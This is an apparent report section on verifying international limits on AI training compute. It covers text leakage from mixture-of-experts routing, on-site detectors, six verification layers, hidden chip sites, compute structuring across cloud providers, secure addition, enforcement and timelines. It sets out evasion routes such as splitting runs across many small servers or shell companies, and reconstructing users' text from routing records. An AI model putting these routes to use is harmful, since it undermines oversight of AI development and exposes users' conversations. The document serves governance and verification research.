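Mixture-of-experts models can leak users' text through the router's choice of sub-networks, called experts. *MoEcho* (2025) recovered users' inputs and the models' answers from traces the experts' activity left in the hardware. The tests used open models on laboratory servers.

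In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to reconstruct text from a model's routing alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model in which each of 24 layers sends every token to four of 32 experts. Their decoder, given only the list of chosen experts, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages.

This is possible because the choices of experts can carry more information than is needed to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to 15.1 bits, and 24 layers can carry up to 363. The choices are partly predictable, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that they contain at most 206 bits per token. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

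Their experiment started from a complete record of the routing, which a physical sensor might not be able to provide. It also covered only short passages and a single model. When they replaced some of the recorded choices with random ones, the decoder recovered less text but still worked.

Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting routing records as carefully as the text itself. A routing log contains no words, but it could still expose a customer's conversation if it left the evaluation environment. This matters for verification because the zero-knowledge design for frontier training would have the prover commit to the router's choices.

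### Recording less

A verifier can reduce these risks by choosing a less detailed measurement. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe takes ten million readings per second from one chip. The simulated meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* needs only two readings per second, each a total for the whole building. Such a meter can reveal the rhythm of a training run, but its readings can carry very little detail about a model's weights or a user's text.

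Even a probe on the chip could record much less, since Gargiulo and Kulp's detector still worked well with about 39,000 readings per second. They did not test which secrets remain in the reduced recordings, so using a slower probe is a sensible precaution that has not been shown to protect privacy.

The verifier also doesn't need to take the recordings away. At two bytes per reading, a five-second recording from the probe takes up 100 megabytes. A detector on site could analyse it, delete it and report a single bit indicating whether it detected training. Reporting one bit every five minutes, or 288 a day, would still reveal a timetable of the prover's training. If the detector pooled its evidence and reported once a day, the timetable would be much coarser.

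Cankaya wants old evidence to remain available because a cheater can't predict what future software will find in it. But in ten years, software may also be able to extract weights or text from a recording that looks harmless today. As a compromise, the prover could store the recordings for an agreed period while the verifier holds their hashes. After an alarm, the prover would have to submit the relevant recording to the evaluation environment.

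An on-site detector is an information barrier, so it raises the same problem the nuclear inspectors had. The prover has to trust that it sends out only one bit, and the verifier has to trust that it doesn't always report "no training". Kimpson recommends testing the detector on known training runs, which would catch a broken detector but perhaps not one with a hidden switch. As in the evaluation environment, each side could supply its own detector, with both reading from the same sensor.

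### What an honest system still shows

In Cankaya's design, the prover keeps the original traffic, and both sides keep the hashes. The verifier can't read the traffic but can count the hashes. If each hash covers 1,000 one-token messages and a pod produces 50 hashes per second, the verifier can estimate that the pod is generating about 50,000 tokens per second. Daily peaks in traffic suggest where the users live, and a sudden rise may mean a new product has launched.

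Cloud customers who rent whole pods are particularly exposed. The verifier may not know a customer's name, but it can see how busy the customer's pods are and when their work starts and stops. The prover may also label the traffic, for example as "answer" or "file download", to help the verifier choose more useful challenges. If all of a customer's pods receive a large file on the same day, the customer has probably switched to a new model.

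The taps could hide much of this by combining a day's hashes into a Merkle tree and releasing only the root. The verifier could still challenge individual records but would no longer see how the traffic varied during the day. However, a tap that stopped working might go unnoticed for a day.

The timing of large projects is harder to hide, because power readings or a series of commitments can reveal it. Harack and colleagues suggest that states negotiate how long after an activity it should be verified. A delay of several months would protect a company's launch plans, but a prohibited six-week run could end long before anyone checked it.

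Leaving the original data with the prover protects it from the verifier, but the prover then has to store customers' conversations until the period for challenges ends. A company that promises to delete conversations on request would need an exception for audits. It would also have to protect an archive that is valuable to hackers.

In a rented data centre, the customer may not want the operator to be able to read the archive either. The customer could encrypt its records and release the key only to the evaluation environment. But if the customer withheld the key, the operator would fail the challenge without knowing what the records contained. The agreement would therefore have to specify who is responsible in that case.

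## How would the methods work together, and how soon?

Every method described so far has a gap that a determined prover could exploit, so a verifier would combine several. The combination helps less if one trick can defeat more than one of them.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues sort more than 20 methods into six layers. A layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four subgoals, from checking declared work to finding hidden data centres. In principle, each complete layer could verify compliance on its own.

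| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The most direct record of what the chip computed | The prover's own chip produces the evidence, and the maker often can't repair flaws after manufacture |
| Network taps | Traffic to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors, combined with re-execution | An estimate of total computation, and a check that the declared work is real | Large margins of error |
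| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff on any kind of violation | Violators may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the prover's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

The last three layers could start soonest, because they need no new technology. They work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose 50 people know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. With only ten people, it falls to 18%. A state hiding a violation would therefore keep the group small, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

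Human sources also protect the technical layers. To defeat a chip's security features, a state needs specialists to find a flaw, staff to tamper with the hardware, or someone in the factory to alter the design, and any of these people might reveal the effort.

### When checks fail together

Suppose three checks each catch 60% of violations. If they fail independently, all three will miss a violation 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch about 94%.

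Now suppose that 30% of violations involve a trick that defeats all three checks. Each check can still catch 60% of violations, but together they can't catch more than 70%. If every violation that escapes one check also escapes the others, the three together catch 60%, the same as one check alone.

The six layers are only partly independent. Network taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse the evidence, so one flaw in a shared facility could weaken both. The chip layer defends against hidden data centres with chips that block forbidden work. But somebody first has to find the factories and the older chips, probably through inspections and intelligence, which other layers also use.

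Combining checks also raises the false alarm rate. If each of the three checks independently flags 5% of honest provers, 14% of honest provers will receive at least one flag. Acting only when at least two checks flag a prover would reduce this to 0.7%, but would also reduce detection from 94% to 65%. The verifier could ask questions after one flag and send inspectors after two.

### Chips nobody declared

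None of the instruments can monitor a chip whose location the verifier doesn't know. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider the search for hidden chips the part of a treaty most likely to fail as violations come to need less computing power. The research group Epoch AI, whose data they use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

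The table shows how quickly a hidden site of each size could reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI treaty draft. The times are based on chips running at half their peak speed.

| Size in H100s | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 23 days |
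| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits inside a 12-metre container | 8 months |

In one test, software that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the MIRI draft, also estimates that the smallest site intelligence services could probably find would have around 10,000 H100s. For smaller sites, it relies on sales records and interviews with technicians who know how to build data centres.

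These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But hiding a site can create other risks of detection. Baker and colleagues point out, for example, that a state could put a data centre under water, but might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, whose employees could report it.

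New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Chips sold before tracking begins would remain a problem.

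### Runs split among cloud providers

A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each job below the reporting threshold. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. The jobs can run in parallel or one after another, with each continuing from the previous job's weights.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes this as fairly easy to detect within one company but difficult across several, because each company sees only part of the activity. Parallel jobs also need to communicate less than they used to. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a language model whose developers trained it over the internet and synchronised the sites only every 38 minutes.

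Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose adding up each customer's jobs across all providers:

1. For every job, the provider records the number of operations, the speed and the bandwidth between servers. If any of these exceeds a threshold, the job counts as possible training.
2. The regulator adds up the customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another.
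3. It also adds up parallel jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. If the combined operations or the average speed exceed a limit, inspectors investigate.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, and a customer uses 4 × 10^25 at each of three providers. Each job is below the limit, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising the jobs doesn't help, because fake activity can only increase the recorded numbers. But a large, honest inference service would also exceed the thresholds. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. They base their argument on reasoning about possible evasions, not on an experiment.

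The weak point is that jobs below all three thresholds are never added to the sum. With a legal limit of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 as the threshold for a single job. One server with eight H100s would need about eight years to reach that, and a job confined to it would produce no traffic between servers. A developer could therefore keep a run out of the sum by splitting it across many such servers, if the servers could train almost independently. Seferis and Fist say this is the one case their method can't handle, but they doubt that such training works at frontier scale.

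Rahman's simulations suggest that small sites are a more serious threat. He estimates that if each site had no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, the hardware would cost $1.6 million for a training run of 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25, and $3.8 billion for 10^26. At the largest scale, so much of the work would be wasted that the model would be only as good as one trained at a single site with 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

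To protect customers, Seferis and Fist would have providers report under an identifier instead of a name. A standard cryptographic method, secure addition, could also hide how much the customer used at each provider. Suppose three providers have recorded 4, 3 and 5 units for the same customer. Each splits its number into three random parts, keeping only the remainder after division by 100:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Hidden number |
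|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 61 | 80 | 63 | 4 |
| Provider B | 25 | 90 | 88 | 3 |
| Provider C | 47 | 12 | 46 | 5 |
| Published sum | 33 | 82 | 97 | 12 |

Every provider keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. It then adds up the parts it holds and publishes the result. The three results give the total of 12, but no provider has seen another's number. Two providers working together could still calculate the third provider's number. All three must also recognise that they are serving the same customer, so the method fails if the developer rents through shell companies that identity checks don't connect.

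Hidden sites and split runs will both become harder to detect. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today, which satellites can find, would need about 1,100 in two years, which they probably can't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the strongest sceptical argument, that frontier training may no longer be physically detectable within a decade. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see its purpose as giving people time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

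### From a mismatch to an accusation

If a check fails, the verifier has to find out whether the cause was a fault or a violation. As Cankaya argued, the parties need to agree on a procedure beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest five steps, each more costly than the last:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the suspicious site more closely, for example by checking more of its records.
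3. It receives more detailed test results than the agreement normally allows. If necessary, people examine the code, starting with the prover's own employees.
4. The prover switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of the penalty.

The second step will often settle the matter. Suppose a verifier finds two mismatches in 300 stretches of training, about as many as hardware faults alone would cause. If it checks another 3,000 stretches and finds about 20 mismatches, hardware faults are a plausible explanation, but if it finds 100, the prover has much more to explain. An honest prover also has a reason to maintain its equipment well, because every investigation takes up its time.

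The parties must also decide who is responsible for a violation. In a rented data centre, it may be the customer, the cloud company or both, and a company may have acted with or without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations. Either should normally notice a violation on its own territory before a foreign verifier does, so failing to report it would suggest involvement. This is only indirect evidence, since the company may have been careless or the violation well hidden.

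### Making cheating a bad bet

A prover that wants to appear compliant, which the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call a "covert adversary", has to stay hidden every time it cheats. If each attempt has only a 10% chance of detection, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one. The verifier therefore doesn't need perfect instruments. It can deter a prover that weighs costs and benefits if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

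Suppose a forbidden model is worth $10 billion to a company and the penalty for training it is $15 billion. If three independent checks together catch 94% of violations, the expected penalty is $14.1 billion, which is enough to deter the company. If the checks share a weakness and together catch only 60%, the expected penalty is $9 billion, and the company would still profit from cheating.

Doubts about attribution have the same effect as poor detection. If the prover can convince others half the time that a detected violation was a malfunction, a 94% chance of detection becomes a 47% chance of punishment, and the expected penalty falls to about $7 billion.

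The formula assumes that the others will impose the penalty. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and military attacks among the options, but all also hurt the countries that use them. A state that expects a decisive military advantage may accept any penalty, especially if it thinks it can finish before anyone acts.

### What could start when

Estimates of how soon verification could work range from "now" to ten years. Much of the difference comes from what each designer is trying to verify and whom the verifier is willing to trust.

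| Approach | Expected timing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Immediately | Needs access, but no new technology |
| Protected computing on existing chips (Harack) | Now, for commercial models | Good enough unless a great power attacks it |
| Network taps and sealed evaluation (Cankaya) | Installation in weeks or months, once the design is ready | Uses parts with existing supply chains |
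| A guarantee processor added to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Under two years to design and test | Avoids waiting for new chips |
| Verified rules for data centres (Harack and colleagues) | Within five years of serious effort | Needs new monitoring hardware and a jointly controlled data centre |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | About three years for a proof of concept | Needs no trust in the prover's chips |
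| Purpose-built verification chips (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Six to ten years | Needs new designs and production |

These periods start when someone commits to the work. Scher and Thiergart published their two-year estimate in November 2024, and the guarantee processor is still a design. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months is a requirement he sets for the system, not a forecast based on a trial.

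Harack is optimistic about existing chips because he starts with companies and regulators that want to cooperate. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, assume that states need to protect military secrets and that developers can train efficiently across many small sites, so they conclude that rules for data centres can't be verified today. The two positions are compatible, since a method can be useful in domestic regulation years before rival states would trust it.

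Adding equipment to existing chips would also avoid the cost of replacing them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They expect external devices to be most useful in the early years, when a violation still requires so much computing power that large margins of error are acceptable. Security features inside the chips could provide more precise evidence later.

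Designers also disagree about what the first instruments should measure. Cankaya thinks total compute, or the split between training and inference, is too coarse a measure to expose secret AI development, because it doesn't show what a model learned or what it does for its users. He wants evidence about individual jobs, including their inputs and outputs.

He is right about rules on a model's data or behaviour, but a compute limit is a rule about the total amount of computation. Passive power meters are a reasonable first step for checking such a limit, because they reveal little and grid companies already have suitable ones. Verifiers could use them to learn how many false alarms honest sites cause before using them to judge compliance. But software can smooth a site's power draw, so the absence of suspicious readings should never count as proof of compliance.

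### Who pays, and what the law requires

Research on these systems has received little funding. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that little or no work was under way on most of the technical problems they listed. The exceptions they name are $4.1 million in philanthropic grants in 2024 for research on guarantee processors and an expected $2 million to $10 million in philanthropic funding, announced in 2025, for governance mechanisms in hardware. The British government has contributed through its research agency ARIA, which commissioned Aarne and Petrie's report, and through the AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic.

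Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilots, then letting intelligence agencies or participants in an international contest try to break the systems, and only then manufacturing them in large numbers. Work on pilots has barely begun.

The main laws on frontier AI do not require such systems. The EU's AI Act relies on developers' own compute figures. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents and forbids them to make misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million. By the formula above, even if detection were certain, those fines would deter only violations worth less than $1 million, apart from any damage to the company's reputation. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers of certain services offered to the public to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms,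 but do not require technical checks on what data centres compute.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could start without new hardware, ask questions that no programmer had anticipated and talk to the staff. But they would learn far more than a power meter or a sealed test reveals. An evaluator couldn't memorise 200 gigabytes of weights but might remember the main settings of a training run, which may fit on a few pages. Harack notes that inspectors can check byte by byte that a program releases only the agreed result, but can't get the same guarantee about a person.

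A company may accept this risk from its own government, whose employees face prosecution if they leak secrets. It would be much less willing to admit evaluators from a rival state. Evaluators inside a company would also be unable to directly observe chips at a site they didn't know about.
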